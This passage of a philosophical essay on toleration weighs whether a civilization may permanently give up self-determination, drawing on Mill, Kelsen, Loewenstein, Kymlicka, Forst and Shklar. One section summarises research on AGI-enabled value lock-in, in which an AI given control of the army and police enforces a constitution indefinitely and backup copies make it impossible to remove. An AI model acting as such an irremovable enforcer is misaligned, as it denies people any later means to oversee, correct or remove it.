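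### Ancestors who are still alive

In the third version, some of the ancestors survive. Hanson expects people to live alongside stronger descendants whose values they dislike. Those descendants might forbid the ancestors' religion or confine them to reservations. The ancestors would then have the same right to defend themselves as any other endangered minority.

Rawls's two exceptions, a sect that starts out strong and one that grows too fast, could both describe descendants who copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than their ancestors. By the time the danger was clear enough to satisfy his test, the ancestors might be unable to act. This is Medina's objection, and it is more serious here than in Weimar. Ancestors could reasonably insist on legal protections and a share of power while they were still strong enough to bargain for them, but it would be unreasonable to suppress every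 young person with unusual ideas, since they would have no evidence that most of these people meant them harm.

The ancestors should also expect to lose some arguments. Descendants who outvote them, ignore their festivals and dislike their music are not persecuting them.

Rawls's point about complaints applies to ancestors too. Suppose they had spent centuries controlling what their descendants could read and believe, as Hanson's value totalitarians would, and the descendants then took over and did the same to them. The ancestors could not complain in good faith, although the descendants would still be wrong.

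## Descendants who freely give up self-determination

Suppose a descendant civilization without censorship votes, after years of open debate and by an enormous majority, to hand all future decisions to a competent, mild authority that nobody can remove. A liberal who wants descendants to choose for themselves seems to have no complaint, since they did choose. Mill considers a smaller version of this problem in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he asks whether a person may sell himself into slavery.

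### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill approaches the question through contracts. People who may run their own affairs may also make agreements about them, and as a general rule they should keep those agreements. But he notes that in England and most other "civilised countries" a contract in which someone sold himself as a slave would be void. This looks like a breach of the harm principle, because the law seems to overrule an adult for his own good. Mill thinks it is no breach, for roughly these reasons:

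1. We leave people's voluntary choices alone out of consideration for their liberty.
2. A person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable, and he usually does best by pursuing his good in his own way.
3. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all use of his liberty after that single act.
4. Once he is a slave, the fact that he stays is no longer evidence that he can bear it, because he can't leave.
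5. So the reasons for leaving his choices alone do not cover this one.

The principle of freedom, Mill concludes, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

Taken alone, that slogan would rule out too much, since anyone who signs a lease gives up some freedom, and Mill admits that ordinary life continually requires us to accept such limits. The fourth step is more useful. If a man turns up every morning to a miserable job, we have some reason to think he prefers it to his alternatives, but we can't infer this about a slave, who isn't free to quit. Mill worries about commitments that people can't back out of, including ones much milder than slavery. He doubts that any contracts, except those about money, should allow "no liberty whatever of retractation".

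The Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt went further, holding that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by saying so. Mill thinks this overlooks the duties such commitments create. Someone who encourages another person to build her life around his promise owes her something, and if a marriage has produced children, they have claims on both parents. Mill concludes that these duties should do little to limit the legal freedom to leave, though they matter greatly to whether leaving is right.

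Mill's exception for voluntary slavery is narrower than it sounds. Under it, a contract to become a slave is unenforceable, but nobody is punished for offering one. A man who obeys a master all day but could leave at any time is within his rights.

In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defends Mill's ban on paternalism against critics who had rejected or weakened it, but his defence is hard to reconcile with Mill's own exception for contracts to become a slave. Arneson distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from a right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. A paternalist who stops someone today may increase his freedom over a lifetime, but she still takes the decision away from him. By this reasoning, a court that voids a slavery contract would give the person more options later but deny him a choice he had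 a right to make.

This is a strong objection to anyone who reads Mill as wanting to maximize people's freedom over their lives. On that reading, the state could also forbid eighteen-year-olds to take religious vows. But even if someone has a right to hand himself over to a master, the police have no resulting duty to return him if he leaves. If he changes his mind after ten years, he could take responsibility for his earlier choice by repaying the price.

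Feinberg asks whether the choice was voluntary. In the formula Arneson quotes, the state may stop someone from harming himself only if his conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if the state must interfere temporarily to find out whether it is. A would-be slave may be drunk, deceived or desperate for money, and a mistake would bind him for life, so a court could reasonably demand more proof that he chose freely than he could ever supply. Arneson objects that such tests tend to confuse voluntary choices with rational ones. If wanting something terrible counts as proof that you did not choose it voluntarily, the state can interfere whenever it thinks you are choosing badly. He adds that even an impulsive choice may express a person's settled character.

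Doubts about voluntariness are a weak objection to a civilization's decision to give up self-determination. A person may sign a contract while drunk, but that kind of impairment is unlikely to explain a decision a whole people reached after several years of public debate. If doubtful voluntariness were the only thing wrong with slavery contracts, a careful enough debate would make it acceptable for a civilization to give up self-determination.

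Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism*, offers a utilitarian reading of Mill. Some critics think that Mill abandons utilitarianism and treats autonomy as the greatest good in itself, for instance when he condemns the life of a servile wife. Fuchs replies that Mill uses at least three senses of autonomy and links it conceptually to happiness, which explains why he would void a contract to sell oneself into slavery while remaining a utilitarian. Applying this reading to a mild, competent ruler depends on whether autonomy is part of happiness or only a means to it. If running one's own life is part of happiness, even comfortable subjects lack that part. If it is only a means, and the ruler manages people's lives better than they would, a utilitarian might have to recommend that they give up self-determination.

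### Voting democracy out of existence

Political theorists began to argue about the collective version in earnest in the 1930s, when fascist parties were competing in elections that they intended to abolish. According to Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), these parties used the rights of speech, press and assembly to discredit parliament, won seats under proportional representation, and built private armies on the pretext of protecting their meetings. Democrats felt that denying anyone these rights would betray their own principles. Loewenstein calls democratic procedure "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city" and concludes that democracy "must become militant".

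In practice this meant bans on party militias and antidemocratic parties, restrictions on speech and assembly, and a political police. The sequel, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, gives Finland as an example of what such measures could achieve in a new state with no experience of governing itself. But Loewenstein also reports a case in which voters did much to defeat a fascist party. The Rexists won more than ten per cent of the Belgian vote in 1936. Their leader forced a by-election in Brussels the following spring, and the prime minister beat him badly.

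The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". Baume and Ragazzoni (2026) explain in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* that he understood the danger. He wrote that democracy defends itself less than any other form of government, and he kept his view after the Nazis persecuted him for his Jewish origins. He would let the state forbid violence but not the peaceful expression of opinions. His main reason was that nobody can prove which political values are correct. He thought the best a society can do is follow the majority, so that as many people as possible agree with its laws.

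Kelsen's premises do not support letting a majority permanently abolish majority rule. If nobody can prove which values are correct, a majority can't be sure enough of its own values to settle the matter forever. If laws should agree with as many people as possible, later citizens should count too, and over a long future they will greatly outnumber the people who voted. Kelsen also insists that the minority "must have a full opportunity of becoming the majority", and an authority that can't be removed denies it that opportunity.

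Baume and Ragazzoni quote Kelsen telling democrats to stay faithful to their flag while the ship sinks, in the hope that "the idea of liberty is indestructible" and will rise again. West Germany was a democracy again by 1949, though it took a world war. A civilization that gives up self-determination can't have the same hope if the new authority really is permanent, because liberty will not return.

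Recent critics of militant democracy worry more about who would use its powers. Baume and Ragazzoni discuss Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, who argue that any decision about who is an enemy of democracy is partly arbitrary, and that governments can use such decisions to exclude ordinary rivals. West Germany, for instance, kept people with far-left sympathies out of the civil service. Baume and Ragazzoni answer the charge of arbitrariness with a 2020 Swiss referendum in which voters extended the law against racism to cover discrimination against gay people. The referendum shows that voters can draw such a line, but not that they will draw it in the right place. Hong (2017) goes further in *Democracy's Twin Challenges*, using Kelsen's own theory to argue that a democracy can suppress antidemocratic speech while preserving free speech in general.

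In *Democratic Self-Defense*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in December 2025, Kjartan Koch Mikalsen accepts some militant measures but thinks that by the time they are necessary, things have already gone too far. Bans may also help populists who say that a corrupt elite is silencing the people. He favours adding a "social" form of self-defence, which would reduce inequality before it drives people towards authoritarian parties. Critics find this condescending because it treats some citizens' opinions as symptoms of poverty. Mikalsen replies that anyone can be swayed by things other than reasons, and that officials have a duty to keep democratic institutions working.

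Neither kind of self-defence fits the abdicating civilization well, because its voters are not poor or angry and nobody tricked them. Nitzschner's (2024) proposal in *Defending what is yet to come* fits better. He thinks most theories of democratic defence wrongly treat preserving institutions and radical change as opposed. In his view, the only value left in existing institutions is their capacity to abolish themselves, since this makes radical change possible, and nobody can know beforehand whether such change will bring liberation or catastrophe. He would therefore defend only that capacity. By this standard, descendants could abolish parliaments, courts and elections as long as later people could abolish whatever replaced them, but they could not install an irremovable authority, even one that governed better than any parliament did.

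Mill's view that a contract to become a slave is void suggests a way to combine Kelsen's tolerance with Loewenstein's alarm. A democracy could let people campaign for abdication, and even win, but refuse to treat the result as binding on anyone who later wants to withdraw. However, a court would have to declare the transfer void, and the new authority would control the courts. Before the transfer, citizens would therefore have to avoid building anything that would make the authority irremovable. Some constitutions try to do something similar with unamendable clauses, which the theorist Schupmann counts among the basic features of militant democracy, but these clauses bind later people too.

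### The people who never voted

People who vote to give up self-government give away other people's liberty as well as their own, unlike a man who sells himself into slavery. People who lose an ordinary election can accept the result partly because they may win the next one, but citizens who voted against abdication will have no later election to win.

People born later have a stronger complaint, because they did not even get to lose. Their case runs as follows:

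1. Each generation has an equal claim to choose its own values and institutions.
2. A generation that sets up an authority nobody can ever remove makes it impossible for later generations to exercise that claim.
3. Having an equal claim does not include the power to cancel everyone else's.
4. Therefore no generation may end the choice for all later ones.

The voters can hardly reject the first premise, since they rely on it when they ask us to respect their decision because it was theirs to make. If they had the right to settle their civilization's future simply because they were the people living in it, their grandchildren will later have the same right for the same reason.

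The voters might answer that the right belongs to the civilization as a whole, which lasts through the generations as a person lasts through life, and that a person of sixty must keep some promises she made at thirty. But if the civilization is a single agent, then by abdicating permanently it has sold itself into slavery, and Mill's argument applies to it directly. Permanent abdication is therefore hard to defend whether the voters treat their descendants as other people or as later stages of themselves.

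Another objection is that every generation limits the next. We leave our descendants cities, languages and a changed climate without asking them. However, people who dislike a city can, with effort, move or rebuild it. The argument concerns arrangements that take away descendants' ability to respond to whatever else they inherit. A constitution that they could change only with near-unanimity would be a borderline case, but an authority that nobody can ever remove clearly falls within the argument.

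The non-identity problem comes up here too, since a new form of government will affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. But as with the manufactured workers, it excuses only the creation of these people, not the authority's refusal to let them vote on its future once they have grown up.

A descendant might not want to vote. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably approve of it because someone would have designed them to. Such a regime wouldn't need secret police, but its subjects' approval, like the obedience of Mill's slave, would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good for them, because it would look the same if the arrangement were bad.

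A more sympathetic defence of abdication is that the alternative may be worse. Forethought notes that it could seem reckless not to lock in one's values if fascists might take over later. Every faction can say this about its opponents, so it can't be a good general reason. The defence would be stronger if a civilization had strong evidence that it would otherwise destroy itself. Later generations can't choose anything if they never exist, so the argument from their equal claim should then give way, but only as far as the danger requires. An authority that controlled dangerous weapons and left everything else to the citizens would usually be enough.

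### Unanimity and immortality

Even if the vote had been unanimous, children born afterward would be subject to a decision they had no part in. The voters could avoid this by giving the authority power only over themselves. Their children could decide whether to join when they grew up, as people decide whether to enter a monastery, and the authority would end if everybody declined. Voters who objected that this defeated the purpose would be admitting that the purpose was to govern people who had not agreed.

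A society of immortals who never have children is a harder test. It has no later generations, so if the vote is unanimous, the argument about their claims does not apply. That leaves Mill's argument and Arneson's reply to it, with more at stake than in an ordinary life. Humboldt's time limit on contracts for personal services looks more attractive here, because an immortal who voted for abdication a million years ago may not remember why. One could argue that she had no right to bind her later selves because they are like later generations, though we normally think a man of seventy still owes the money he borrowed at thirty.

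The immortals might also make sure they never regret giving up self-determination. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that a religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt. Immortals who did this after the vote would never want their self-determination back. Mill's argument gives us a reason we could think them very foolish. But if they all understood and made the choice, and nobody else has to live under the result, we should probably tolerate it, as we should tolerate people who waste their own lives on the digits of pi. This would no longer hold if they ever had a child, or if they kept animals or digital minds whose treatment the authority now decided.

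### Not caring, delegating and locking in

People can give up self-determination without making it impossible to get back. In one civilization, people might stop valuing autonomy and ask a wise adviser each morning what to do, then do it, because working things out for themselves bores them. If a curious grandchild can ignore the adviser, read old books and persuade her friends to hold an election, nobody has taken anything from her. We may find such a society sad, but we have no more reason to interfere with it than with the pi-reciters.

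In another case, the citizens might hand over all decisions to an authority but keep the power to dismiss it. They would be like Rawls's believer, who accepts a religious authority but keeps the right to change her mind. Each generation can renew or end the arrangement, so it keeps its claim to choose.

A power to dismiss rulers can become useless, though. Mill warned that if government absorbed all of a country's talent, everyone else would lose the ability to manage anything. He thought the Russian bureaucracy had become so strong that even the Czar could not govern against its will. In more rebellious countries, where people expect the state to do everything for them, he thought a revolution would change the ruler while "everything goes on much as it did before". Citizens who have not made a public decision for three hundred years may have the right to dismiss their rulers but not know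 how to run the water supply. Leaving them some public business to manage themselves, such as schools and local roads, would help.

It would also help if its power expired unless people renewed it. *How to make the future better* recommends this for major new institutions, such as a national project to build superintelligent AI. It cites the international project behind the first global communications satellite network, Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Automatic expiry is especially useful for people who have lost interest in politics, since they are unlikely to campaign to remove anybody.

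But a time limit can fail if the authority uses its term to extend its power. Forethought describes a government that expects to hold power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty, so that it never has to give up power. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The authority must therefore not run the vote on its own renewal, or control the information and the police that an honest vote depends on. If it does, the abdication may already be permanent, even if it is legally temporary.

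Of these arrangements, only permanent lock-in denies later people the power to choose. A civilization could drift into it from either of the other two, since people who do not care about choosing will not notice when they lose the ability. That is a reason to monitor those two arrangements, but not to treat every society that obeys a wise adviser as if it had already locked itself in.

### Could a lock-in really last?

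Until now, no vote could have settled the future for good, because rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, and rivals invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, might remove these obstacles. They think AGI would make it technologically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

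In Forethought's summary of how this might work, a dominant government would train an AI with the goal of enforcing a constitution, and give it control of the army and the police. The government would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Every so often, someone would reload the original version to check that later ones had not drifted, as if Americans could bring back James Madison to ask what the Constitution meant.

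The scheme works only if someone can give an AI exactly the goal they want and no outside power is strong enough to interfere. Showing that it is possible does not show that it is likely. Forethought makes an informed guess that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That share is large enough to make the fourth test case a practical concern.

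Researchers use "lock-in" in different senses. Finnveden and colleagues define it by a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. Their definition therefore includes rulers who could change course but almost certainly won't. The abdicating civilization's authority, for example, might be able to resign, but its citizens couldn't make it do so. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that the philosopher William MacAskill conflates the takeover of the world by an immortal power with a long competition that leaves the fittest values most common. The distinction matters here because such a competition might leave later generations with just as little choice, without any earlier generation having decided to take it from them.

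There is also a case for some binding commitments. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers, each with an even chance of becoming so strong that it can take nearly everything. Both might prefer a guaranteed half, but they have to agree while neither knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards. The main risk it raises is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. It gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for very little.

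The equal claim of later generations does not rule out a deal like this. If it works, neither power becomes an authority that nobody can remove, so later people may well have more choice than they would without it. Forethought also suggests precautions that would suit a people giving up self-determination. An agreement could have an expiry date, a cap on how much anyone may commit, or a clause that cancels it if an impartial judge later finds that the parties reasoned badly, even given what they knew at the time. Citizens confident that their new ruler was wise should not mind such a clause.

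### The fourth civilization

We should tolerate most of what the abdicating civilization does. Its people may be tired of politics, and we would be meddling if we tried to make them like elections. They may campaign to end politics and, if they win the vote, obey their chosen authority for as long as they like.

Descendants who vote to hand their self-determination to an authority are not entitled to have others tolerate making that arrangement permanent. Citizens who voted no, and people born later, are entitled to a chance to reject it. Once the last voter dies, nobody alive will have agreed to the authority while free to refuse it.

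This is still a much smaller wrong than the cruel civilization's. The authority is mild, the citizens are comfortable, and most of them may never think about the vote. An outsider who could help either them or the manufactured workers should help the workers first. The authority might well win a new vote in every generation, and it could remove most of the objection quite easily by holding those votes and leaving if it lost.

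## Whether toleration depends on valuing autonomy

The objection to the irremovable authority was that people born after the vote have as much right to choose as the voters had. A contented subject of that authority might be unmoved. Neither she nor anyone she knows wants to choose, and she might ask why her society should meet a standard that nobody in it accepts. If a liberal can only reply that autonomy is valuable, she may conclude that liberals claim to be neutral but tolerate only people who value autonomy.

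### The dilemma of procedural endorsement

Her complaint is most awkward for someone who has tried hard to be neutral. Imagine a man who says he will accept any values his descendants adopt, as long as they adopt them through free and informed discussion. This is procedural endorsement in its pure form, and it leads to the following dilemma:

1. A purely procedural endorser accepts any values that people reach by the right procedure.
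2. People who follow the right procedure may come to reject autonomy and vote to abolish the procedure itself.
3. He must then either accept the abolition or refuse to accept it.
4. If he accepts it, he has no objection to a future in which nobody ever chooses their values freely again.
5. If he refuses, his reason cannot be the procedure, because the procedure produced the decision. He must think that free choice is valuable whatever people decide about it.
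6. Therefore he either accepts the permanent end of free choice or holds a substantive value after all.

He could define the right procedure so that no vote to abolish it counts, but the definition would then rely on his commitment to free choice without stating it.

A better reply is that the voters went through the procedure and their grandchildren will not, so he can endorse the voters' values without endorsing whatever their grandchildren come to believe. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why he should mind that the grandchildren won't go through it. Someone who accepts the result of a fair lottery need not want more lotteries. If he wants later people to have free discussions too, he must think such discussions are worth having.

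Someone who accepts the abolition of free choice because people freely chose it does not contradict himself either. The political philosopher Rebecca Lowe answers the similar complaint that people in a democracy can vote democracy away. She says that a country which does so is no longer a democracy, and that the complaint is really about how stable democracies are. But someone who accepts the abolition has no answer for a citizen who later wants to choose and can't, and few people who say "let them decide" would be happy with that.

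So most liberals need a substantive value to justify toleration, though it doesn't have to be autonomy. Several philosophers have looked for a justification that people who don't care about autonomy could share.

### The Ottoman millets

In his chapter of Heyd's collection, Will Kymlicka uses the Ottoman Empire to argue that liberals must value autonomy. From 1456 until the empire collapsed during the First World War, its Muslim rulers recognised three other communities, or millets: the Greek Orthodox, the Armenian Orthodox and the Jews. Each had its own courts and schools under a patriarch or chief rabbi. Non-Muslims had to pay special taxes, wear distinctive dress and get a licence to build a church, and they could not seek converts. Within those limits they ran their own affairs.

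The Ottoman millet system did little for dissenters. The Muslim community punished heresy and apostasy, and the Christian and Jewish communities also restricted their members' freedom of conscience. Kymlicka calls the system "a federation of theocracies". In 1856 the Ottoman government told the non-Muslim millets to adopt more democratic constitutions, but their reformers were a small minority and the patriarchs kept power.

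Rawls wrote as if the only alternative to individual freedom of conscience were endless civil strife. The millets show that religions can also live in peace while each controls its own members, so the need for peace between religions does not explain why anyone should protect a heretic from her own bishop. Kymlicka thinks only autonomy explains this. People have an interest in being able to question their aims, because their aims may be mistaken. He concedes that something like the millets might serve people better if they could not revise their deepest commitments, or gained nothing by doing so.

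Halbertal (1996), in *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights*, doubts that the millets were a case of mutual toleration, because the Muslims held the power and the weaker communities had no choice but to put up with everyone else. He also denies that individual freedom rests on autonomy. Rawls and Kymlicka both mention Saint Paul, who converted on the road to Damascus, as someone who revised his aims. Halbertal thinks Paul would have described the conversion as something that happened to him and made him a new person, not as a change of mind after weighing his options. On this account, Paul had no wish to consider alternatives afterwards.

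Halbertal argues that if toleration existed to protect rational revision, Paul's new faith would have no claim to it, and others could force him back to his old one. But that would obviously be wrong, because it would destroy what mattered most to him. Halbertal calls this the harm argument and compares a person's right to her way of life with her right over her own body. Her right to her way of life ends where she denies others the same right. He would therefore stop the Pueblo, a Native American people, from refusing housing benefits to members who become Protestants.

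Halbertal's harm argument works for descendants who never revise their commitments. A woman who has loved the digits of pi since birth would lose as much as Paul if somebody made her stop. But the argument protects only commitments that people already have. A child in the intolerant civilization might have become a dissenter if she had ever heard a dissenting argument, but she has no commitment yet for the censors to destroy. The same is true of people raised to be content by an authority that nobody can remove. Kymlicka's argument that people have an interest in finding out they are mistaken covers both cases, so the harm argument is a useful addition to the argument from autonomy but cannot replace it.

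### Autonomy as the ground of toleration

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that, at least in societies like ours, people cannot live well without autonomy, which means making their own lives and requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. Different worthwhile lives call for different virtues, and people with the virtues suited to one often dislike those who lead another. Raz concludes that anyone who values autonomy must be ready to tolerate what she dislikes. He does not extend this toleration to practices that damage people's autonomy.

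The intolerant civilization crosses that limit, and so does an abdication that nobody can reverse. The harmless civilization is a more interesting case because Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. If reciting pi is a waste of a life, choosing it does not make it better. Raz would still oppose forcing people to stop, because threats and prison take away far more of a person's autonomy than the freedom to pursue one worthless activity. He might worry, as Schmidt would, about the young woman who finds nobody to teach her physics.

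The cruel civilization shows that autonomy cannot be the only basis for limiting toleration. Its citizens deny autonomy to any worker who has aims of her own. But a worker too simple to have aims would suffer just as badly, and someone who cared only about autonomy could not explain why making her suffer was wrong.

Defenders of autonomy may also value other cultures for the wrong reason. Kymlicka argues elsewhere that liberals should protect minority cultures because a culture supplies the options from which its members choose. Peetush (2003), in *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations*, replies that this gives liberals no reason to protect a culture that does not centre on individual choice. Tibetan Buddhist communities, for example, treat compassion as part of what a person is, not as one option among several. Many Aboriginal peoples regard the land similarly. Peetush quotes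 a Blackfoot chief who said his people could not sell the land because they could not sell the lives of men and animals.

Peetush adds that Kymlicka does not properly distinguish non-liberal societies from oppressive ones. A people can organise its life around shared ends without mistreating anybody. The pi-reciters could be such a people, if it had never occurred to them that reciting was a choice. A liberal would be right to leave them alone, but it would be rather strange to do so only because they gave one another options.

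Descendants who reject autonomy have little reason to accept Raz's ideal. Raz thought a liberal might reasonably want communities that do not support autonomy to change. But he also thought that breaking them up would often leave their members unable to live well anywhere, so one must often tolerate them. Kymlicka's argument has wider appeal, because a believer who wants to serve the true god has some reason to find out whether she is serving a false one. It will not persuade people who are certain they are right, or people who enjoy reciting digits and do not think there is anything to be right about.

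### Conscience and diversity

Kukathas bases his archipelago on conscience and relies on the right to leave. The American political theorist William Galston starts from value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values and no scale on which to rank them all. Autonomy is one of these values, and obedience to a tradition may be another. So a state that insists every good life must be autonomous favours some genuine values over others. Galston would let groups live by obedience if their members have a real chance to leave.

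Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, argues that value pluralism gives liberals no reason to abandon autonomy. He says pluralists are not relativists, because they think some supposed values are shams. They also think pluralism is true, so they should regret it when people believe that only one way of life is good, as the strict religious groups Galston wants to protect often seem to. Galston answers that some goods depend on illusion, so it can be better for people to hold false beliefs. Weinstock replies that the believer does not think of her faith as a useful illusion, because she cares about the truth as much as anyone and thinks she has found it.

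Members of such a group could say instead that other lives are good too, but that they have no choice about their own. Weinstock considers three things they might mean:

- Their values could be as fixed as their height. He finds this implausible, since people do convert, and it would leave them unable to tell whether their own values were genuine.
- They could mean that their upbringing gave them a strong inclination. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he had spent his career defending values close to those of his parents, who were active in the Montreal labour movement. Such a person would still change her mind if the evidence were strong enough.
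- They could have decided to treat their values as beyond question, which may be what Martin Luther meant when he said that he could do no other. That decision is itself an exercise of autonomy.

Weinstock concludes that nobody can really value anything without some autonomy, and that a pluralist who cares about values must therefore care about autonomy too.

This argument is persuasive about human beings, but the autonomy it establishes is very thin. Weinstock anticipates the complaint that he has turned autonomy into mere agency. By his standard, the voters who abdicated were autonomous when they bound themselves, and it doesn't follow that anyone must be able to undo what they did. Descendants might also edit themselves so that their values really were as fixed as their height. Weinstock would say they could no longer tell genuine values from shams, but they might not care, and Halbertal's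 harm argument would still protect them from people who wanted to improve them.

Weinstock's practical argument is harder to answer. Galston wants members of a group to know about other ways of life, to be able to judge them and take them up, and to have the skills to live outside the group. Suppose a community teaches its girls that a decent woman never works outside the home. To meet Galston's conditions, the state would have to control the girls' schooling and teach them that their parents are wrong about women, which is what an autonomy liberal would have done anyway. If Galston asked for less, he would leave the girls unprotected. Weinstock thinks autonomy liberals should make some concessions too, because staying faithful to one's values takes as much autonomy as revising them.

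He also tells a fable about an island, Homogenea, where everyone has the same ancestry and religion. The islanders quarrel over whether men should wear religious headdress in public, and the legislature bans it in schools. The losers cannot ask for an exemption because they have no separate community. A century later, some of their descendants have formed their own church, and a court exempts them. The islanders disagreed about values from the start, but the exemption became possible only once the dissenters were a group. A theory that protects diversity by protecting groups would therefore do little for the dissenters of the intolerant civilization, who may be scattered individuals without a church.

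Kukathas and Galston would readily leave the pi-reciters alone. They would object to the cruel and intolerant civilizations because the workers and the prisoners cannot leave. They would probably accept even an authority that could not be removed, if its subjects could easily leave. Descendants who care nothing for autonomy may still want to follow their own consciences, especially if other people might one day outnumber them. But someone may also believe that conscience requires them to persecute others, and such a person has little reason to respect anyone else's conscience.

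### Fair terms among reasonable people

Rawls came to think that a liberalism based on autonomy was "but another sectarian doctrine". In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he starts instead from reasonable people, who want to live with others on fair terms and accept that people can reason well and still disagree about religion and the good life. A Catholic, an atheist and an admirer of Mill could all support the same constitution for different reasons. The law would treat each as free to change her aims, even if the Catholic privately found it unthinkable to see herself apart from her faith.

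Kymlicka doubts that a religious parent can keep her faith so separate from her politics. If leaving the faith is the worst thing that could happen to her children, she has a strong reason to oppose laws that make it easy to leave. Hutterites resisted this sort of law when they refused to share their colony's property with members they had expelled. Kymlicka concludes that Rawls demands as much of non-liberal minorities as Mill did, and only explains the demands differently. A sense of common citizenship may not help these minorities either. Kymlicka draws on the historian Kemal Karpat, who found that when the Ottomans tried to create one, self-governing communities became minorities whom others could outvote.

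Rawls can answer that the Catholic needs protection from other churches, and that she gets it only by accepting the same rules for her own. This answer is good in a country with many churches, but it would be weaker in a descendant civilization where everyone had belonged to one faith for a thousand years.

Rawls holds that toleration ends where people deny one another equal basic liberties, and that an agreement to give up such a liberty is void even if it was voluntary. He would therefore reject both the censorship and the permanent abdication, but leave the pi-reciters alone. On his view, the cruel civilization's workers are entitled to fair terms if they are capable of living as citizens. Simpler minds are a problem for him because he thought it wrong to be cruel to animals but did not see how to extend his theory of justice to them.

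### The right to be given reasons

*Two Stories about Toleration* (Forst 2010) describes two ways of practising toleration. In 1781 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II allowed Lutherans, Calvinists and Greek Orthodox Christians to worship in private, but their churches could not have bells or a street entrance. Forst calls this the permission conception, in which an authority grants toleration as a favour that it can take back. The millets seem to fit this conception too. An earlier generation's toleration of its descendants might also fit, if that generation thought of leaving them alone as generosity.

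Forst prefers a respect conception, under which people who disagree deeply treat one another as equals. He bases this on a right to justification. Anyone who imposes a rule on others owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject and that everyone affected could share. Nobody may claim a right that she denies to others or assume that they share her values. Forst does not base toleration on autonomy as an ideal of the good life, because he thinks it unclear that a life of unexamined tradition is worse than an autonomous one.

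His model is Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who fled to Rotterdam. Bayle argued that a church which persecutes others because its own doctrine is true assumes what they dispute, and that any other church could make the same claim for its own doctrine. This argument does not depend on persecution always failing. That matters because Augustine had argued that force could help people see the truth, and experience suggests that indirect pressure does sometimes change what they believe.

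Forst's principle rules out the censors of the intolerant civilization, who appeal to a doctrine their prisoners reject. It also rules out permanent abdication, since the voters claimed an authority over their society that they denied to everyone born later. The cruel citizens could hardly give the workers a reason the workers could share. The principle does not rule out the pi-reciters, who impose nothing on anybody. However, a mind that can suffer but cannot understand reasons would need someone to ask for them on its behalf, and the principle does not obviously explain why anyone should.

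Forst wants his test to be one that no reasonable person could reject, so that using it is not itself intolerant. Besch (2010), in *Diversity and the Limits of Liberal Toleration*, argues that the test doesn't meet this standard. Some philosophers have informed and careful disagreements with Forst because they believe that moral principles can be correct whether or not everyone could accept them. If their disagreement is reasonable, then the test can be reasonably rejected and is intolerant by Forst's own standard. If Forst calls it unreasonable, he is being dogmatic unless he has an argument that doesn't assume the test.

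Besch's objection does not apply to the thinner idea that people deserve some kind of reason, which he thinks Forst's opponents can also accept. But even that idea is not morally neutral. *The Right to Justification by Rainer Forst*, a review of Forst's book, quotes him calling the right to justification a "substantive individual moral right". Loch, in *Universalitätsanspruch respektbasierter Toleranz*, quotes the view that it is "a contingent achievement of human history", which would mean that descendants could lose the idea.

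They would find it harder to dismiss than an ideal of autonomy, though. If censors tell a dissenter why they are imprisoning her, they have begun to justify themselves, and she can ask whether they would accept the same reason from her. She can't ask this if they imprison her without giving a reason.

### The avoidance of cruelty

The political theorist Judith Shklar thought liberals did not need to agree about the highest good. In *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) she begins with the worst evil, which she takes to be cruelty and the fear it causes. By cruelty she means the strong deliberately hurting the weak for purposes of their own. She worries most about governments because they have the most power to hurt people. She died while preparing a paper on toleration for the conference that led to Heyd's collection, so applying her view to toleration takes some guesswork.

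Shklar's view explains what is wrong with the cruel civilization better than the other views do. It is enough that the citizens hurt the workers, even if the workers have no aims, consciences or arguments. The intolerant civilization is a less obvious case, since its prisoners live in comfort. But everyone outside the prison knows that people who argue are locked up, and Shklar wanted to free people from that kind of fear. The pi-reciters frighten nobody, so this objection does not apply to them.

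The abdicating civilization's subjects have nothing to fear at first. Shklar would still distrust their rulers, because she thought that people with unchecked power usually abuse it. Her objection depends on that risk, so someone who cared only about cruelty would not object to rulers who were certain to stay mild forever.

Descendants who reject autonomy could still see that cruelty is bad, because nearly any being that can suffer has a reason to want protection from it. However, the cruel citizens already dislike their own pain, and that dislike does not give them a reason to care about the workers' pain.

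| Ground of toleration | Where toleration ends | Harmless | Cruel | Intolerant | Abdicating | Appeal to descendants who reject autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Damage to people's ability to form and revise their aims | Tolerate | Reject, if the workers can have aims | Reject | Reject if permanent | Little, unless they care whether they are mistaken |
| Conscience or diversity | Members cannot really leave | Tolerate | Reject | Reject unless dissenters can leave | Tolerate if people can leave | Some, if others might outnumber them |
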